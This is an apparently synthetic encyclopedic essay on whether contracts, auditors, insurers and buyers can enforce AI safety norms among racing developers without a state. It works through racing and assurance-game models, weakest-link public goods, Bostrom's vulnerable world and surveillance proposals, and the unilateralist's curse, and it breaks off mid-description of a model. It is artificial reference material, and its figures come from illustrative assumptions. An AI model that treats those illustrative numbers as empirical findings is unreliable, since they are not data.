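# Private enforcement of AI safety norms: can developers, auditors and buyers stop cheating in a race without a state?

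## The race, the safety norm and the argument for a state

Private enforcement of AI safety norms is the attempt to hold AI developers to shared safety rules through contracts, auditors, insurers, trade bodies and customers, without a government's power to compel. It matters most when developers are racing each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. An old argument suggests they were right to turn to a government, because private parties cannot give one another enough confidence that nobody is cheating.

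Suppose five companies are each close to finishing an AI system much more capable than anything on sale. A final round of safety testing would take three months. A company that skips it ships first and probably takes most of the market. But if its system has a serious fault that testing would have caught, the fault harms everyone: the company that skipped, the companies that tested, and people who have never used an AI product. Each company would prefer that all five test. But each also sees what it would gain by skipping, and knows that the other four see this too.

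*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this kind of case. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

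Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, since the team would have won one time in *n* anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), provided this is less than 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1 (an extreme case in which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster), two teams settle at a safety level of one half. Five teams settle at one fifth, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, five teams still face a 60% chance.

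These figures come from assumptions, not data, but they illustrate the problem. In the five-team case with full enmity, if every team chose maximum safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be five times as large. No team can get this gain by being careful on its own, because it would just lose more often.

### The terms

A race is a contest in which being first to a capability brings a large prize and safety work takes time. The contestants are frontier developers, the companies or other bodies able to train AI systems that are among the most capable of the day. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the large prize is an assumption. Latecomers to a market sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from work the pioneers paid for. If the same is true of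 AI, developers have less reason to rush.

A safety norm is a shared rule about how carefully or how fast developers may build dangerous AI. Defection, or cheating, is breaking that rule, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Askell and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a company cooperates while it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and defects when it lets its investment fall below that level. The five companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete over price, features and talent, provided all of them run the test.

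Free-riding is benefiting from the safety that others provide without contributing to it. It usually arises with public goods, such as street lighting or clean air, which are impractical to exclude anyone from and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes public goods that people produce by contributing (such as volunteering for an army) from those they produce by holding back (such as limiting pollution). Companies in an AI race produce safety mostly by holding back. If all five companies skip the test, there is strictly no free-riding, because nobody has produced any safety for others to benefit from. The encyclopedia still counts this as a free-rider problem, in its strongest form.

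Assurance is well-founded confidence that others are keeping the norm. It concerns rivals' conduct, not their ability to build AI. The distinction matters because Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger in their model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability. Private assurance comes from contracts, auditors, insurers, trade bodies, reputation or buyers, with no public power to compel. A hold-out is a developer or buyer that refuses to join an arrangement the others have joined. A state is an authority that can compel people in its territory who never agreed to its rules, including hold-outs.

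### Three meanings of "without a state"

People who argue about whether AI safety can do without a state often have quite different situations in mind.

In the purest version, the libertarian thought experiment, no state exists, and free people with property rights and contracts have to handle a danger to everyone. The philosopher Huemer (2020) argued in *The Case for Tyranny* that political freedom has so far been almost entirely good for humanity, but that freedom combined with advancing technology produces existential risk, a risk to the survival of the species. A commenter on the online post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* wrote that libertarian remedies can deal with outcomes that everyone opposes, but not with outcomes that *nearly* everyone opposes, such as four AI companies using AI to take over for their own benefit. Game theory and laboratory experiments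 bear most directly on this version, because the simplest games have players and payoffs but no authority. Theories of stateless law are also relevant to it.

In the second situation, which is the ordinary one, states exist but do little or nothing. California and New York have written some duties into law, including testing, published safety frameworks and reports on each frontier model, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Governments have done much less to slow the race itself. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* in September 2026 that policymakers around the world were struggling to find consensus, even as the big developers came to support a slowdown.

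The record of other dangerous industries and most of the record of AI companies' voluntary pledges bear on this second meaning, because courts could still enforce contracts and legislators could still step in. A success in these cases therefore leaves open whether private assurance would have worked without a state. A failure is stronger evidence against private assurance, since it failed even with that help, but the law can also hinder it. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals. By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising AI companies on this problem.

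"Without a state" can also mean that no authority stands above national governments. A law that binds every developer in California does not bind one in Beijing. The relevant evidence for this meaning includes arms and climate treaties, and estimates of how far one country could slow down before another overtook it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow so closely behind. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone and lose less of its lead than many people expect. If that is right, the absence of a world government matters less than it first appears. But the estimate concerns only rivalry between countries, and does not show whether American companies could restrain each other.

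### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. One careless developer can harm everyone. Careful work by the other four companies does not protect them, or anybody else, from the fifth.
2. Each developer gains by cheating, or fears that the others will cheat. Either is enough to start the slide. A company with no wish to cut corners may still do so if it expects to lose to one that will.
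3. Restraint therefore needs detection, and a penalty larger than the gain. If cheating brings a gain *G* and a cheat pays a penalty *P* with probability *p*, the threat deters only when *p* × *P* is greater than *G*. At a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.
4. Private bodies cannot impose detection and penalties on hold-outs. An auditor needs an invitation to enter the building, and a trade body can expel only its members.
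5. Buyers cannot do it either, since some of them will buy from the cheat. Many cannot tell a careful system from a careless one, as Askell and colleagues point out, and some who can tell will prefer whatever is cheaper or better.

So private assurance fails.

The argument for a state needs each of these premises for a different reason. If one careless developer could do only local damage, it might be enough for most developers to follow the norm. If no developer gained by cheating or feared that others would cheat, the norm would not need enforcing. And if auditors or customers could penalize a hold-out, a government would not have to.

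Even with all five in place, the argument shows only that private assurance fails. The case for a state also requires that a state can detect and punish what private bodies cannot, and that it will do so. Even then, public enforcement takes resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties as replacing one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, since society could have saved the resources it uses for monitoring and punishment if people had simply cooperated.

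### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

The link between assurance and the state goes back to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. Where two people make a bargain and neither performs at once, Hobbes wrote, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". With no power over them both, any reasonable suspicion voids the bargain. Hobbes saw only two things that make people keep their word: fear of the consequences, and pride in not needing to break it. He thought the pride too rare to rely on, above all among people pursuing wealth or command. If a common power can compel both sides to perform, the person who goes first no longer has good grounds to fear that the other will default, and so can reasonably go first.

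James Miller has a similar worry, which is unexpected from a Smith College economics professor who earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. He accepts the label "AI doomer" in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*. His earlier essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* builds up to AI through a series of externalities, which are harms that a business does to people outside the transaction. A noisy bakery annoys its neighbours, and they can bargain with the baker. A bakery that pollutes a whole city has too many victims for bargaining, but city and national governments have handled such pollution reasonably well. Pollution of the whole planet requires cooperation between governments, which is weaker. Politicians have little reason to act if the harm is also years away, and even less if people disagree about whether it is a harm at all. Miller argues that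 AI has all of these features.

Customers make the problem worse by buying the cheaper bread. Each might prefer every bakery to be quiet, but one person's purchase makes no noticeable difference to the noise. Developers and their staff reason the same way. A company that slows down expects others to overtake it, and an engineer who resigns expects to be replaced. Miller concludes that the race could continue even if everyone in it believed it was heading towards extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to lower the risk.

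That argument counts against markets but only weakly supports the state, because governments also become less reliable with each step up Miller's ladder. Miller suggests letting the existing AI companies collude to slow the race, an idea he takes from Adam Smith's remark that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. He admits that the colluding firms might become too powerful. A commenter on the essay replied that the plan gives every member a large incentive to defect, which is Hobbes's difficulty again. The same commenter doubted that governments would manage better, because they never coordinated to prevent the build-up of nuclear arsenals.

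Tim Juvshik, a philosopher then at Clemson University, argues more directly for public enforcement. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of anything stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Juvshik pointed out that nobody had a way to enforce such a pause. He compared AI to a city subway, where each passenger does best by dodging the fare as long as enough others pay. Companies that ignored the pause would get ahead and still share in whatever safety the other companies' pause produced. He treats AI itself as the public good, while the five-premise argument treats safety as the public good, but the incentive is much the same. He wants regulation backed by large fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. He also notes that one country's law would leave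 other countries free to ride, and compares the problem to the Paris Agreement on climate, which the United Nations cannot enforce.

Some developers now make a similar argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that only law can secure general compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

The resistance comes partly from people who think governments do not yet know what to enforce. Dean Ball, a policy writer, made this case in early 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*. He uses "private governance" to mean all rule-setting, enforcement and dispute settlement outside formal governments. He argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems properly, so the first rules will probably be wrong. A state has to change its rules slowly and predictably, because it can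 take people's property and put them in prison. Private bodies can experiment because they lack that power, though premise 4 counts the same lack against them. Ball still wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies, so he is not defending a stateless order. He also concedes that trusting the AI field to help govern itself is a risk.

Formal work also gives the resisters some support. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race for supremacy in some domain of AI. In the model, punishing all risk-taking, whether or not a developer had promised to be safe, can lead to bad outcomes for society. Letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and then punishing only those who break it, leads to good outcomes in every scenario the model covers. Either peers or an institution could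 do the punishing, so a state is optional, at least in the model.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offers evidence from outside AI. She studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries, and found that some prevent overuse without state regulation or private ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions she thought this required: good information about costs and benefits, a resource that members see as important to their goals, members who value a reputation for returning cooperation, open communication, informal monitoring and sanctions, and a history of solving problems together. Small groups with a strong shared identity meet these conditions more easily than large ones.

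## Does safety require that nobody cheats?

Premise 1 of the argument for a state is that one careless developer can harm everyone, however careful the others are. If so, a safety norm that four out of five developers keep may be worth very little. Whether the premise holds depends on how the developers' separate efforts combine.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work like this. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for what each of *n* people contributes and X for the amount that everyone gets. He distinguished three rules:

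- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. When neighbours fill sandbags before a flood, every bag counts the same, whoever fills it.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). If each household on a low island looks after its own stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). A group of hikers can follow whoever brought the best map, and the other maps add nothing.

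Some goods fall between the sum and the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his earlier paper, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, X is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, X is the weakest link. If the weights start high and decline, everyone's effort matters, but the least careful person's matters most.

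The rule also determines whether a larger group is safer. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems that depend on many people's work. Reliability rises with the number of people under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work easily. It falls under the weakest-link rule, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard to take care.

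### Five developers

Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁵, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one developer cuts corners and its chance rises to 20%, the total rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁴, or about 23%. Even if the other four became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 20%.

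This looks like a weakest link, but there is a difference. Once a sea wall has one low stretch, a second stretch of the same height lets in no higher a tide. A second careless developer does add to the danger:

| Developers who cheat (out of five) | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 67% |

AI risk, at least in this example, is closest to Hirshleifer's in-between case, so partial compliance is worth having. Persuading one of two cheats to comply cuts the risk from 38% to 23%, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule the risk wouldn't fall until both complied.

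The calculation treats the five disasters as independent, but they might not be, since developers share methods and could share a blind spot. This hardly matters with one cheat, because the total risk is at least the cheat's own 20% and at most 24%, the sum of all five risks, however closely the developers' failures are connected.

A bigger limitation is that the combined risk can be high even if nobody cheats. Twenty developers who all keep to a 1% limit have a combined risk of about 18%, not far below the risk from five developers when one of them cheats. If people will accept a total risk of only 1% from five developers, each has to stay at about 0.2%.

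### If the cheat is far behind

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the first AI to succeed matters. With a 20% risk of disaster if a cheat wins and a 1% risk if a careful developer wins, the overall risk is 20% × *w* + 1% × (1 − *w*), where *w* is the cheat's chance of winning. The risk is 1% if nobody cheats, 4.8% if the cheat has a one-in-five chance of winning, and 10.5% if it has an even chance. A careless developer that is unlikely to win therefore adds little risk, although cutting corners can also improve its chances.

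But this relies on the first AI deciding the outcome. If it does not, a careless developer that finishes second can still cause a disaster, and its lag only delays the danger. A safety norm also shortens that lag, because it slows the developers who follow it. If they work at half speed and a cheat six months behind works at full speed, the cheat catches up after a year.

The careful developers could use the year to build defences. Anthropic's chief executive predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI systems will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, there is some reason to doubt premise 1, since careful work by four companies could protect people from the fifth.

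The protection would have to be very good, though. In the five-developer example, if the careful developers can stop half of the disasters that the cheat would otherwise cause, the total risk falls from 23% to about 13.5%. If they can stop nine in ten, it falls to about 6%. To get back to the original 4.9%, they would have to stop 19 out of 20.

Whether safety can survive some cheating depends on the kind of disaster. If the danger is that AI will break into computer systems, developers with a lead could use their own AI to find and repair the weak points first. If the danger is an engineered disease, a few months' notice may not be enough to vaccinate the world. Varian's paper includes a simple model of an attacker and a defender, which fits the case of criminals using a careless company's AI. If defence is cheap relative to what it protects, and attack is expensive relative to what it gains,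 the attacker gives up. If the attacker has the advantage instead, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker still keeps attacking.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company sells AI systems that might be used for defence. But in the same essay he also proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, so he does not treat defence as a substitute for rules.

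Defence also has a free-rider problem. One good defence can protect everybody, which makes it roughly a best-shot good, so each developer may wait for another to pay for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in the laboratory. As theory predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot. This is somewhat reassuring about prevention, since people tend to do their part when they see that it decides the outcome. But an AI developer may gain an advantage over its rivals by doing the least prevention, an incentive that the weakest-link model leaves out.

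### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the same problem for technology in general. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

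The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

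How much compliance the world would need depends on the danger. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, no single bomber would end civilization, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. If a team of five could release a disease that killed billions, safety would require stopping every such team. If global warming were much worse than it is, the world could still tolerate a few polluters, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and states can punish polluters afterwards. Bostrom also says that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could give a few powerful actors an incentive to do something ruinous.

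Bostrom thinks that making sure nobody misuses the easiest and deadliest technologies may require watching everyone. He imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this would take less than 1% of world output. It might save money by reducing ordinary crime.

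The more serious drawbacks are political. Bostrom notes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He thinks some dangers would also require effective global governance, and if followers of a bad ideology took over a world government, they might never lose power. He does not judge whether the protection would justify these drawbacks, and he regards the hypothesis itself as an open question.

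Although the surveillance system would be dangerous, Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view to build it. Building it would take years, and the warning might come only days ahead. He suggests that states could build the system and leave most of it switched off, but concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions the urn metaphor. He argues that engineers develop technology in steps from what already exists, rather than at random, so researchers could map the dangerous branches and governments could steer away from them. A safety norm would then have to cover a narrower range of activities, although someone would still have to keep people off the dangerous branches.

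Ćirković's other objection is that oppression creates people who want to destroy civilization. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. We can only guess at the size of any such effect. But if even one successful attempt would be catastrophic, a surveillance system could defeat its purpose by radicalizing a handful of people.

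Bostrom's claim is much narrower than the call for immediate mass surveillance that critics sometimes take it to be. As a commenter on the online post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replied, it concerns what would be necessary if one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. This limits how far his hypothesis supports premise 1. He shows that almost everyone must comply *if* a technology is destructive and easy enough, so premise 1 needs separate evidence that AI is such a technology.

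A race between five companies does not call for universal surveillance with Bostrom's "freedom tags", because an inspector would have to watch only those companies. Bostrom himself doubts that watching citizens would do much when the problem is the incentives of a few powerful actors. Universal surveillance becomes relevant only if dangerous AI gets cheap enough for small groups to build.

### Honest mistakes

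A developer can also break a safety norm with good intentions. Suppose ten developers are each considering a dangerous step, such as letting an AI system direct its own training. All ten care only about the common good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if individual judgments aren't biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two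 in 1859 and expected them to do little harm.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure could fall as low as 5%.

The curse can also block an agreement that needs everyone to join. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a good agreement harmful, the chance that at least one refuses to sign is again 40%.

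Honest mistakes need a different remedy from selfish choices. A developer who expects no disaster will not worry much about liability for causing one. It might respond to a penalty for taking the step at all, or to the news that the other nine thought it dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group share information, defer to a vote, or allow for the likelihood that anyone about to act alone is the most optimistic among them. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

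An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that lone actors do more harm than good. It cites Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that a good deal of progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries, and that following their principle would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. But they also say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is somewhat persuasive against a general rule of conformity, but much less so against a norm for steps that could cause an irreversible worldwide disaster, because no number of useful leaks would make up for such a disaster.

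### How much compliance is enough

It is possible to put a rough number on how much cheating is tolerable. Let *R* be the highest total risk that people will accept, *q* the chance that the cheat's system would cause a disaster if nobody stopped it, and *t* the share of those disasters that the careful developers fail to stop. With four careful developers at 1% each, one cheat is tolerable as long as

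1 − 0.99⁴ × (1 − *q* × *t*) ≤ *R*.

Suppose *q* is 20%. If people will accept a total risk of 10%, the careful developers have to stop a little over two-thirds of the cheat's disasters. If people will accept only 5%, they have to stop about 19 in 20. If the limit is 3%, no defence against the cheat is enough, because the four careful developers exceed it by themselves. If the cheat is further behind, the careful developers have longer to prepare, which should lower *t*.

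Safety requires nearly complete compliance only among the developers who could cause a worldwide disaster before anyone can defend against it, and the norm has to be strict enough for the number of developers in that group. Premise 1 is too strong if it means that every developer must comply, because those outside the group can cheat for a while without much effect. The group may be only a few companies at first, but it grows as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, unless defences improve faster.

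## Why a developer would cheat: free-riding and mistrust

Premise 2 covers two motives, the gain from cheating and the fear that others will cheat. A free-rider and a mistrustful company look alike from the outside. But good evidence that rivals were testing would lead the mistrustful company to test too, while the free-rider would still cheat.

### One number apart

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to cheat. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both cheat, each gets 2. A careful developer whose rival cheats gets 0. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The two games differ only in what a developer gets by cheating when its rival is careful.

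| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | Cheat | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat | Careful | **5** | **3** |
| Cheat | Cheat | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. More confidence in B doesn't help, because A would cheat even if it were certain that B was careful.

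In the assurance game, A wants to do whatever B does. If *p* is A's confidence that B will be careful, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cheating, so care is better when *p* is above 2/3. Two developers who both prefer mutual care will still cheat if each is only 60% confident that the other will be careful.

Premise 3 of the argument for a state, that restraint needs both detection and a penalty, is therefore too strong for an assurance game. Good enough evidence that the rival is being careful can secure restraint without a penalty.

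When there are more developers, each needs much better evidence that its rivals are careful. Suppose there are six, and any one cheat spoils the result for those who are careful. Each developer must now be more than 2/3 confident that all five rivals are careful. If the rivals decide independently, and each is careful with probability *p*, then *p*⁵ must exceed 2/3, which requires about 92% confidence in each rival. At 90% each, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%, so the developer cheats.

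If the five rivals tend to act together, for example because they all read the same safety research, 67% confidence in each could be enough. A stronger temptation to cheat raises the confidence needed. If the payoff from cheating on careful rivals is 3.9 instead of 3, care is still the best response to careful rivals, but each developer needs 99% confidence in each rival if they act independently.

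### Which game is the AI race?

A developer's incentive to cheat depends largely on whether it would share in any resulting disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, because racing is so dangerous that a state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the winner's gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

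Whether a developer cheats depends on more than the size of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing country, each of which can race or observe a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The safety level is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 in a race. Here we interpret 0.85 as a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. We also assume that the countries are evenly matched, and that a country raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% if it races while the other observes the moratorium.

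If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), racing alone is worth 0.62 and a joint moratorium 0.50, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser still does fairly well (*W* = 0.3), a joint moratorium is worth 0.85 and racing alone 0.81. Racing is still the better reply to a country that races, by 0.72 to 0.70, so this is an assurance game. Disaster is equally likely for a given racer in both cases, but coming second is worse in the first.

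Developers can also disagree about which game they are in. If A thinks that cheating on a careful rival is worth 3 and B thinks it is worth 5, B will cheat whatever A does. A would have been careful, but it expects B to cheat, so it cheats too. In the six-developer case, one company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can lead the other five to cheat, even if none of them agrees.

### What would change the game

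Askell and colleagues define the underlying problem broadly enough to include both games. All the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it should defect, given what it expects the others to do. They call the payoffs *a* for mutual cooperation, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for mutual defection. Cooperation is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

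Five changes make this easier to satisfy:

- more confidence that the other company will cooperate (a higher *p*)
- a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*)
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher *b*)
- a smaller gain from cheating a cooperator (a lower *c*)
- a worse result if everybody cheats (a lower *d*).

In the assurance game above, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the required confidence from 67% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither compensating a careful company that falls behind nor making mutual recklessness worse stops companies from cheating on rivals they trust. It becomes an assurance game only if mutual care has a higher payoff than cheating on a careful rival. Liability for accidents could bring this about, as could customers who pay extra for safe systems.

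Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. This gives hope that AI developers' incentives can be changed, but less hope that they can be changed without a state, since regulation and liability both rely on public power.

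If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. Visible distrust spreads in the same way, so trust can build up or collapse. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. Askell and colleagues admit that their account is oversimplified. Real companies can be more or less careful, may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

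*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models how group size affects the temptation to free-ride. In the model, people who follow an ethical norm give up a fraction *c* of what they have. Everyone in the group also faces a risk *r* of losing a fraction *m*, but only if too few people follow the norm. So one person's cooperation makes a difference only when the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short.

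Suppose that cooperating costs each person a tenth of their endowment, failure would cost them half of it on average, at least half the group must cooperate to prevent failure, and every other member is as likely to cooperate as not. In a group of five, which needs three cooperators, one person's choice decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. Cooperating therefore saves that person an expected 19% of the endowment, at a cost of 10%. In a group of 20, one person's choice decides the outcome only 17.6% of the time, and the expected saving of 9% is less than the cost.

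If the group of five needs all five members to cooperate, no member can free-ride, because a single cheat makes the group fail. The only remaining reason to cheat is mistrust. With the same costs, each member cooperates if it is more than about 67% confident that each of the other four will.

LaCroix and Mohseni then simulate a population of 100 whose members copy those who do better. Under some parameter values, nearly everyone ends up defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under others, the population can settle either at near-universal defection or at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Universal cooperation is stable only in rare cases. Small groups, norms that require little sacrifice and a high perceived risk of failure all help cooperation, while a demanding threshold hurts it.

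On this account, it helps that there are few frontier developers. But LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend many small groups with their own norms, which suits research ethics better than a race. This is because in their model a group that fails harms only itself, and a member who cheats avoids the burden of taking care but wins no prize for finishing first. A frontier developer that cheats might harm everyone and also win the prize.

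### Teams, enmity and knowledge of rivals

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and the desire to win tempts teams to cheat. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, will take fewer precautions than even perfectly careful rivals if capability matters little enough (µ is less than *e* × *n*). Better assurance about rivals' conduct would not stop them, because they are not acting out of fear that rivals will cheat.

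Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety level to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and the runner-up gives up.

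If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The more capable team still wins, but it has to cut safety enough to discourage the team behind it.

A third version lets each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. With capabilities between 0 and 1 (µ = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
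|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case here, and adding teams raises it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) supports the second result with a later model, in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

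As an exception, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Ignorance is safest throughout the table, but the model leaves out the use of openness between developers that matters for assurance, which is checking that rivals are keeping a norm. The teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so they can use what they learn only to judge how much safety to give up.

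### How carelessness spreads

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine which habits would spread if developers imitated whoever was doing best. A careful team needs *W* rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A careless team works *s* times as fast, so it needs *W*/*s* rounds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together share it. Each round also brings a small benefit *b*, minus a safety cost *c* for careful teams.

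A team that always skips safety work has a probability *p*ᵣ of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and a team that skips it half the time has half that risk. In each round that a team skips safety work, it may also be caught and lose that round's benefit. A team can always do the safety work, always skip it, or start by doing it and then copy its rival's last move.

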